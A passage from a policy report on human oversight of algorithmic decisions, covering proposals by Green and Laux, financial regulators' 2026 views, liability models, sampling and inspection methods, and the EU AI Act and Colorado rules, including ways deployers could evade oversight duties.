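Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. The proposal would prohibit some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the tool. For other uses, whether an agency could use the algorithm would depend on how much individual judgment the decision needs and whether the algorithm is trustworthy. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair for the task and outsiders can inspect how it works.

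| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps | Only people |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that the combination improves decisions and that people can do the oversight expected of them. Green would start with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and repeat them with the professionals who will use the tool. The agency would then publish its case and wait for approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments can't use the technology until the elected council has discussed their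 report in public and approved it.

Nevada officials tested the AI tool on old appeals. Under Green's proposal, they would also have had to give referees a set of the resulting drafts, including wrong ones, and count how many errors the referees caught. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, argues that lawmakers shouldn't rely on oversight if tests show it failing to prevent harm. More practice with a system may not fix a poor result. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people kept following poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

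The main drawback of Green's proposal is that people decide alone until the evidence arrives, which is poor protection if they are slow, prejudiced or less accurate than the tool. The Swedish screening trial suggests a way around this. It randomly assigned women to AI-supported or ordinary screening, so the tool helped patients while the trial produced the evidence. A benefits agency could randomly assign a few hundred appeals in the same way, and have experienced lawyers recheck every decision before it went out.

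### Institutionalised distrust

Evidence from before launch goes out of date, and an agency has reasons to present it favourably. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, therefore borrows from the theory of democracy, in which elections, courts and the separation of powers make government more trustworthy by assuming that officials may fail. Laux distinguishes people who can affect a decision as it is made, such as the referee, from those who correct it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal boards. Either may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux proposes six principles, which could work in Nevada roughly as follows:

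- Justification: the agency shows by experiment that its referees can catch the tool's errors.
- Periodic mandates: outside auditors serve a fixed term, so they have less reason to please the agency in the hope of another contract.
- Collective decisions: several people decide the hardest cases. Laux would prefer three to the two that the AI Act requires for face matches, because two people are too few to gain much from pooling their judgments.
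- Limited powers: no single body controls all the checking, and auditors with similar expertise can check one another.
- Accountability: a worker can appeal or sue when oversight fails.
- Transparency: the agency publishes how its referees did in tests, and discloses any AI that helps them check.

Some of these principles conflict. For example, an auditor who leaves after three years takes away much of what they learned about the tool. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence, which seems right. Publishing test results may stop a manager from pressing referees to hurry, but referees won't learn from it how the law treats people who quit because of illness.

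Laux generally welcomes Green's demand for evidence but warns that it suits some goals better than others. Everyone can agree to count deaths and injuries, but people disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair, so a written justification could give a false impression of certainty.

Laux also raises the possibility of liability claims against individual overseers who fail intentionally or negligently. This could easily recreate Elish's crumple zone. A law that allowed such claims should first require the organisation to prove that the overseer had the time, information and authority to reach a different result.

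### What financial regulators said in 2026

Financial regulators have come to doubt case-by-case review for a more practical reason, the speed of AI agents. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024, and might now be growing faster still. According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, she called relying on a person to oversee every agent action "unlikely to be realistic" and said better accountability frameworks might be necessary.

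A month earlier, Alexander (2026) had reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) considered it more important to retain overall accountability. The FSB coordinates financial regulators internationally but can't impose rules. Its draft guidance of June 2026 gives the main responsibility to a bank's directors and senior managers. They set the limits on AI use, which could include a ban on fully automated decisions in critical areas, and provide enough skilled staff. People independent of the development team test the systems, and the bank's board receives regular reports on how they perform.

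The Financial Stability Board's (FSB's) draft guidance keeps a role for human review. The law firm Freshfields counts six forms of oversight in it, from approving every decision to much lighter arrangements, and a bank should choose the form that suits the risk. For systems that act too quickly or too often for people to follow, the draft suggests that banks use AI to monitor other AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The final guidance followed in October and contains 12 recommended practices (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

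Breeden was talking about agents that trade and make payments, perhaps thousands of times an hour. The speech doesn't imply that a loan officer who decides 20 mortgage applications a day should stop reading them. Banks also have their own reasons to prefer broad principles to detailed duties. At round-table meetings in February, most participants from regulated firms told the Bank of England (2026) that they didn't yet see a need for detailed AI-specific rules.

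### Accountability without reviewing every case

A law that didn't require a person to check each decision would need other ways to find errors, and someone with the power to act on them. British banking rules offer a model for the second requirement. Since 2016, banks have had to name the senior manager responsible for each main area of the business. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

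For AI decisions, those steps could include testing reviewers with seeded errors, employing enough reviewers and acting on bad results. The manager would need control of the budget and the power to switch the system off, because a compliance officer with neither would take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

The organisation can then monitor outcomes, such as cancers that appear after a clear scan or refusals that an appeal board reverses. When outcomes are ambiguous or slow to appear, it can have a random sample of cases decided again. Suppose a benefits agency issues 50,000 decisions a year, and experienced referees decide a random 1,000 of them again from the case file, without seeing the AI draft or the original result. If the two decisions differ, another referee settles which was right. If 30 of the original decisions turn out to be wrong, the error rate across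 all 50,000 is probably between about 2 and 4 percent.

Deciding the sampled cases by hand takes 2,000 hours, at two hours each, compared with 25,000 hours to review every decision for 30 minutes. It also keeps four referees in practice, each deciding 250 cases a year, which may preserve more skill than having 17 people edit drafts. But the sample corrects errors only in the cases it includes. If 3 percent of decisions are wrong, about 1,470 people outside the sample would still have a wrong decision.

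Independent automated checkers could reduce that number by examining all 50,000 decisions and sending suspicious ones to a referee. For instance, a second AI system could list every document in a file and flag any that the draft doesn't mention. The agency would have to use the same random sample to measure what the checkers miss.

Finally, the law could require the organisation to suspend a system when oversight fails. From December 2027 at the earliest, Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to stop using them if they have reason to think they pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A more specific rule would set an error limit in advance, so that managers can't argue about it after a bad result. The rule would need to allow for chance, because if the agency checked 80 cases a month and suspended the tool whenever more than 5 percent were wrong,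 a tool with a steady error rate of 3 percent would exceed the limit about one month in eleven. Exceeding the limit should therefore lead to a larger sample within days, and to suspension if that sample confirms the problem.

Suspension is a credible threat only if the agency has people who can decide cases by hand. Otherwise, its managers will have to choose between a faulty tool and no decisions at all, and will probably keep the tool running.

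### Liability and the incentive to keep skilled staff

Liability can make skilled staff worth their cost, as long as the organisation pays for most of the harm it causes. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation that paid for only 30 percent of the harm kept less than a quarter as much skill. Real organisations may pay for even less, because many people never discover the error or can't prove it. If a wrongful refusal costs a worker $5,000 and only one worker in ten gets compensation, the agency would have to pay each compensated worker $50,000 to bear the full cost on average.

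In business contracts, liability can also help clients find out who has kept their skills. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes the problem with the example of an engineer who signs off on a structural calculation by AI. The AI makes everyone's work look equally good, so a client can't tell whether the engineer could have caught a mistake. Bauer's solution is for the firm to promise a payment if the work fails. Leaving out fixed costs, the promise costs the firm on average:

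Expected cost = L × π × (1 − ρ) × θ

Suppose a failure costs the client £100,000 and the client can prove half of all failures (θ = 0.5). The payment, L, must then be at least £200,000 to make up for those the client can't prove. If the AI fails in 5 percent of jobs (π = 0.05), promising to pay for failures that staff miss costs £1,000 per job for a firm whose staff catch 80 percent of them (ρ = 0.8), and £4,000 for one whose staff catch 20 percent (ρ = 0.2). If clients will pay £2,500 extra for the promise, only the more skilled firm profits, by £1,500 per job. That gives it a reason to keep its engineers in practice, if doing so costs less.

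This works only if the firm can afford the payment and a court will enforce it. Courts in some countries won't enforce much more than the client's actual loss. English courts may enforce a larger sum if it protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to that interest. Bauer formally models what happens if keeping human skill counts as such an interest, using the AI Act's oversight duty as the setting. The penalties in the model are sums promised in contracts, not fines under the Act.

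In the model, courts recognise the interest only if these promises separate skilled firms from unskilled ones, and the promises do that only if courts enforce large enough sums. Some legal systems can therefore settle on enforcing either large promises or only compensation. For England, Bauer puts the tipping point at 1.77 times the client's loss. Above it, the market comes to expect courts to enforce large promises, and below it, only compensation. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough that firms can't pay this much, the market comes to expect only compensation and continues to do so after the cover returns. In the model, the United States and Austria stay at compensation whatever insurers do.

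These figures come from a calibration based on legal sources, not from observed contracts, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining professional skill as a legitimate interest. Firms could also avoid much of the problem by drafting their contracts differently, perhaps by making regular practice part of the service they sell. Bauer, who discloses running a compliance advisory firm, treats the model's results as conditional on courts accepting the argument.

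Insurance can weaken the signal even when insurance is plentiful. If an insurer charges both engineering firms the same premium, the promise costs them the same, and the skilled firm gets no reward for its skill. A companion paper, *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), concludes that extra insurance helps clients recognise preserved skill only if insurers inspect how people actually work with the AI. For example, an insurer could ask for the results of seeded-error tests and charge lower premiums to firms that do well.

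A contract offers little protection to most of the people this report covers, such as benefit claimants and job applicants. Our worker can't take the appeal to a rival agency with a better guarantee. Legislators would have to create the liability, and the EU has made little progress. Laux noted that a proposed AI Liability Directive appeared not to apply when a human overseer came between the AI output and the damage, which would have given organisations another reason to add an overseer. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. According to Bauer, that leaves a revised directive on defective products, which EU countries must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes defects easier to prove, but it is aimed at manufacturers, so it may not help a patient whose hospital let its reviewers' skills decline.

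Financial penalties also work less well on public agencies, because taxpayers pay them. Barring the agency from using the tool, or penalising the manager responsible, may be more effective.

### Errors that monitoring misses

A random sample measures common errors well but often misses rare ones. Suppose the benefits tool makes a disastrous mistake in one case in 10,000, perhaps by confusing two people with the same name. At an agency that makes 50,000 decisions a year, that would affect about five people annually, and a sample of 1,000 decisions would have less than a 10 percent chance of including any of them. A referee who read every file might notice the wrong date of birth at once. The agency could sample unusual cases more heavily, but only if it knew roughly what to look for.

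Other errors cannot be measured. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that for many oversight decisions the true outcome is difficult or impossible to identify. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Having a second person decide the case shows only whether the two agree, and in the Joint Research Centre experiment, people brought their own preferences to the choice with or without AI. The employer can still compare how the system treats men and women, but that won't show which individual applicants it misjudged.

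Automated checkers have a different weakness in that they may share the faults of the system they check. Suppose the main system makes 1,000 errors. A checker that catches 90 percent of them would leave 100 if its mistakes were independent of the main system's. If it shares the faults behind 400 of the errors and misses them all, but catches 90 percent of the rest, 460 remain. In Bauer's model, a checker built on the same underlying AI model as the main system makes failures harder to prove. If shared errors cut the chance of proof from 50 to 30 percent, the engineering firm would have to promise about £333,000 instead of £200,000. A regulator could require the two systems to come from different providers, but should still test how often they make the same mistake.

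### A person who can listen

An agency that makes few errors may still leave people feeling that nobody heard them. Green cites research in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions that call for ethical judgment or attention to someone's circumstances. The professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues also saw their value in assessing an applicant's particular situation, though the experiment didn't test whether they did this well.

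The agency could meet this need by offering a hearing to everyone it refuses, instead of having someone review all 50,000 decisions. A referee would decide each case without an AI draft and could reverse the result. If the agency refused 20,000 people and a tenth of them accepted the offer, it would hold 2,000 hearings a year. Some would reveal errors the random sample had missed, because the worker knows about the doctor's letter and can ask why nobody mentioned it. But people who are ill, busy or discouraged are less likely to accept, so the agency would need to keep sampling the decisions nobody challenges.

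## Enforcement, cost and ways of evading the rules

The authorities that enforce AI laws may not have enough staff to check whether human oversight works. If an inspector asked the Nevada agency whether its referees can still catch a wrong draft, the agency could produce its oversight policy and training certificates in minutes. Those documents wouldn't show whether a referee would notice the missing doctor's letter, and better evidence takes longer to gather.

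### What an inspector can verify

The table ranks five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | Managers know what the law requires | Whether anyone follows the policy |
| Training certificate | A reviewer took a course | Whether the reviewer can resist bad advice |
| Decision log | Who decided, how quickly, and whether they changed the output | Whether they understood the case |
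| Test result | How many known errors reviewers caught | Whether the agency rehearsed them or sent only its best |
| Unannounced exercise with the AI switched off | Whether the people on duty can do the task themselves | Whether a wrong AI output would mislead them |

Logs are better at exposing bad reviews, such as Cigna's 1.2-second refusals, than at confirming good ones.

To prevent rehearsal, the inspector could arrive unannounced with 80 closed appeals from another office, switch off the AI tool and give eight files to each of the ten referees on duty. At half an hour per file, the exercise would take four hours. If 40 of the workers deserved benefits and the referees awarded them to only 20 of those 40, the referees' true success rate on such cases would probably be between 35 and 65 percent. A test this rough would reveal a serious decline but not a small one. The agency would lose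 40 hours of work, enough to check 80 drafts. To test for automation bias as well, the inspector would need a second set of files with AI drafts, some of them wrong.

### Records that current laws require

The Colorado General Assembly requires deployers to keep, for at least three years after a decision, the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft that the department later revised, listed what a deployer would record when a rejected person asks for a human review: the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the time of the review, the evidence available and a written justification for the result. The list included no measure of how well the reviewer catches errors.

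The EU's AI Act will require deployers who control a high-risk system's automatic logs to keep them for at least six months. Only the logs of certain biometric systems have to identify the human reviewers. Six months may be long enough to investigate one complaint, but an inspector checking whether reviewers had got worse over two years would find the early records gone. California's civil rights rules require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which would make such a comparison possible.

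Many deployers may lack basic records. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, describes readiness checks at about a dozen organisations. Given a week, most couldn't have produced a record of how they used each high-risk system. Asked for evidence of human oversight, teams tended to point to an organisational chart. The sample is small and Sharma runs a consultancy, but a chart is clearly poor evidence that anyone reviewed the systems' decisions.

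### Who would inspect

In the EU, market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, will supervise most high-risk AI systems. Financial supervisors will generally cover banks, and data protection authorities, which also enforce the GDPR, will cover many police and migration systems. The AI Act requires governments to give these authorities enough expert staff but doesn't specify how many. An official who can check a provider's technical documents may not be able to judge whether a radiologist read a scan competently.

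Colorado leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026), the official estimate of the law's cost to the state, provides for 0.4 of a lawyer's post for one year to write the rules, at $46,190 plus about $10,000 in central costs. JBC Staff (2026), who advise the legislature's budget committee, reported that an earlier estimate had been 0.8 of a post. The state budgeted nothing extra for enforcing the rules, because it assumed that existing staff would handle complaints alongside all other consumer complaints and that companies would mostly obey the law.

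Enforcement that relies on complaints works badly when people can't see the error. New York City has enforced a law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The agency checked 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies. An outsider would find it even harder to discover that a referee had overlooked a letter than that an audit was missing.

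Sector regulators are probably best suited to run tests, because they already employ people who know the work. A medical regulator can assemble scans with known answers, and a banking regulator can judge a loan file. Private auditors could help where the state lacks expertise, but the regulator should choose them and bill the deployer.

### Europe's delay and its missing standards

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, lending and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The later date could apply to much diagnostic AI, which EU law often treats as part of a medical device.

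The European Commission proposed linking the start of these duties to when technical standards and other guidance became available. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, so the duties can begin even if the standards aren't ready. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act, including one on human oversight. They missed the April 2025 deadline, and later that year adopted emergency measures intended to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

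If a provider follows a standard the Commission has formally accepted, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standard on oversight covers how providers design their systems, so it might specify what a screen has to show a radiologist, but it wouldn't specify how a hospital proves that the radiologist can still read a scan without help.

The delay is defensible because companies would otherwise have to spend money on compliance before knowing what it involved. But reviewers will meanwhile work with AI for another 16 to 24 months, so authorities could recommend a baseline test of unaided performance without waiting for a standard.

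### The Colorado lawsuit and federal opposition

Colorado's law applies from 1 January 2027, but the attorney general can't yet enforce it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 over the state's earlier AI law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI and the US Justice Department argued the earlier law's anti-discrimination duties violated developers' freedom of speech. The Justice Department's involvement was the Trump administration's first court action to limit state regulation of AI. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reports that the attorney general joined the request for a pause after saying there would be no enforcement until the rules were finished.

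The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) also covers the replacement law. It prevents the attorney general from even investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make that request, so the deadline is about 17 December 2026. If the court ruled at the end of March, an employer could ignore every request for human review until mid-April without risking a penalty from the attorney general. The law also gives rejected applicants no right to sue under it.

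Companies may disagree about who benefits from the pause in enforcement. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order does not limit the pause to xAI.

The law that replaced Colorado's AI Act may be harder to challenge than the original. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law drops mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. xAI could still object to the remaining requirements, such as the duty to explain an AI system's role in a decision.

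Even if the law survives, until 2030 the attorney general must normally give a deployer 60 days to fix a violation before seeking a fine, which can reach $20,000 per violation. A deployer could therefore do nothing until it receives a notice, unless the state can show that the deployer broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws more broadly. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Attempts to override them through Congress had failed by the time Jenner & Block wrote about the Colorado case. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* on a federal proposal that mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. A company deciding whether to train reviewers or hire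 more can't be sure that a state law requiring this will last.

### Business and civil society on Colorado's rules

Businesses had about six weeks between the adoption of Colorado's rules on 19 November and their start on 1 January. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in October, asked for at least twelve months. The attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw pointed out that this isn't binding. Technology and banking groups also objected to the timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Their complaint is fair because six weeks is enough to write a policy, but probably not to hire reviewers and test them. A short deadline therefore encourages weak compliance.

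Crenshaw also argued that the October draft would penalise accuracy. The draft presumed that an AI output had influenced a decision if, among other things, the two were consistent, so a careful manager who independently reached the same conclusion as a good tool would trigger the presumption. Agreement is weak evidence of influence, but the employer could rebut the presumption by showing how the manager decided.

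Civil society groups wanted stronger rules. In October comments, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. An example in the August draft shows how. A shop's AI system refuses a customer a credit card, and the customer asks for a human review. The reviewer confirms that the system worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the cutoff, but doesn't have to examine the underlying evidence, so the review wouldn't reveal a misleading score.

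The two sides also disagree about records. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, said that detailed records of each review could expose businesses to lawsuits. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, asked for records, made at the time of the review, of what the reviewer considered. Thornhill has the better argument, because without such records even a careful employer could not prove its case. But Crenshaw was right to object to a line in the August draft stating that a full reversal indicates a meaningful review. That line could lead an employer to reverse a few sound decisions for show.

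### What oversight would cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the time spent on human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year, depending on the use. If a reviewer costs €40 an hour, €8,000 pays for 200 hours, or 400 half-hour reviews. An agency with 200 drafts a day would use that up in two days. The estimate might suit a small employer that hires occasionally, but it is too low for a busy benefits office.

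Colorado's official estimate covers only the state's own costs. It assumes that state agencies can start complying within their existing budgets and will ask for more money if they need it. This may be optimistic, since an earlier official analysis, *HB 25B-1009* (2025), refers to unfunded costs that agencies had estimated under the previous law. On costs to private deployers, the Colorado Attorney General said anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication. In October, Crenshaw complained that the department had still provided no figures for what businesses would pay.

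By a rough calculation, most of the money would go on employing enough referees to read the files. The benefits agency needs 17 referees to check 200 drafts a day properly but employs five, so it would have to add 12 full-time posts. If each of the 17 spent eight hours a year on training, eight on testing and 24 on practice without AI, that would take 680 hours. If three lawyers each spent half an hour on every one of 200 test cases to agree on the answers, that would add 300 hours. The total of 980 hours is a little over half of one full-time post. A deployer that complains about the cost of oversight may therefore mean the cost of reading the cases, which it would also have to pay without AI.

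Small deployers have a different problem, because some costs don't shrink with the number of decisions. A landlord who rejects 30 applicants a year might need only an hour or two for human reviews, but spending 300 hours to prepare a test would be disproportionate. The landlord may also have no second person to conduct the review. The August draft called for a reviewer who hadn't made the original decision "whenever feasible". The factors for judging whether a review was commercially reasonable included the deployer's size, the cost and the availability of qualified reviewers. A deployer that considered a review unreasonable had to prove it, and reviews were presumed reasonable for severe and irreversible denials of a basic need, such as housing.

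Letting small deployers share the work of testing and review would be better than exempting them altogether. An exemption would be simpler, but a rejected tenant loses the flat however many properties the landlord owns. If 30 small deployers used the same test, each would pay for ten hours of preparation, and they could review one another's contested decisions.

### Calling a decision advice

An employer can leave its software unchanged and rename the "reject" label "low priority". Since Colorado exempts tools that only summarise material, the employer might also replace a score with a summary that makes some applicants sound weak. In August the state proposed two tests for deciding whether an output had influenced a decision. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the second test would make it easier for companies to claim that their tools fell outside the law. In October comments,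 Crenshaw welcomed the department's decision to adopt the second test.

A regulator could close this gap by measuring the tool's influence directly. The employer would hide the tool's output, whatever the employer calls it, for a random 5 percent of applications. If recruiters reject 40 percent of the people the tool ranks low when they can't see the ranking, but 90 percent when they can, the ranking is affecting decisions. At an employer with 20,000 applications a year, recruiters would read 1,000 without the tool, which would take about 83 hours at five minutes each. They would also get some practice at judging applications themselves.

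### Moving review to a contractor

A deployer might pay another company to conduct its reviews, then claim that it doesn't know how the contractor's staff work. But the contract price can show how little time they have for each case. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and the contract pays $3 per case, the fee covers at most six minutes of review, and less after overheads and profit.

The law could make the deployer as responsible for a contractor's reviewers as for its own, and require the contract to give inspectors access to those reviewers' records and test results. Caseload limits should apply to a reviewer's total work for all clients, as they do for people who examine cervical smears at several laboratories. Otherwise a reviewer with four clients could take on four times the limit. The main drawback is the expense, since a 30-minute review would cost at least $15 in wages instead of $3.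 That would remove much of the reason for using a contractor.

### Scripted reasons

The August draft required reasons specific to the evidence, rather than a description of how the AI system generally works. This requirement would catch a reviewer who pastes the same sentence into every file, but probably not one who has AI write a different reason for each file.

An inspector could instead pick 20 decisions from that day and ask the reviewers to explain them. The reviewers could look at the evidence again but not their written reasons. A reviewer who really rejected the doctor's letter as irrelevant should be able to find it and explain why it was irrelevant. At 15 minutes each, the interviews would take five hours of the reviewers' time and five of the inspector's. Some honest reviewers will be nervous or forgetful, so a poor interview should lead to a proper test rather than a penalty.

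### Dropping AI on paper only

A bank could announce that its loan officers no longer use an AI score, even though the score still appears on another screen or officers paste applications into a general chatbot. The bank's managers might not know. Sharma describes asking teams to list their AI systems. They named three or four obvious ones, and then someone from human resources mentioned a screening tool that was being piloted.

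The law could count any AI output that staff see or request about a person as use of AI, even if the official procedure doesn't mention AI. Inspectors could compare the bank's list of systems with its software invoices and the providers' access records. They could also check how long decisions take. If officers needed 40 minutes per application before the bank introduced AI and five minutes with it, they should slow down once the bank stops using it. If they still take five minutes, they are either still using AI or not reading the applications.

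Comparing invoices and decision times might take an inspector a day or two. Monitoring everything employees type into a chatbot would cost more and intrude on their privacy, so inspectors should do it only when the cheaper checks suggest a problem. A bank that has really stopped using AI would have little trouble passing an unannounced exercise, because its officers would already be deciding every application themselves.
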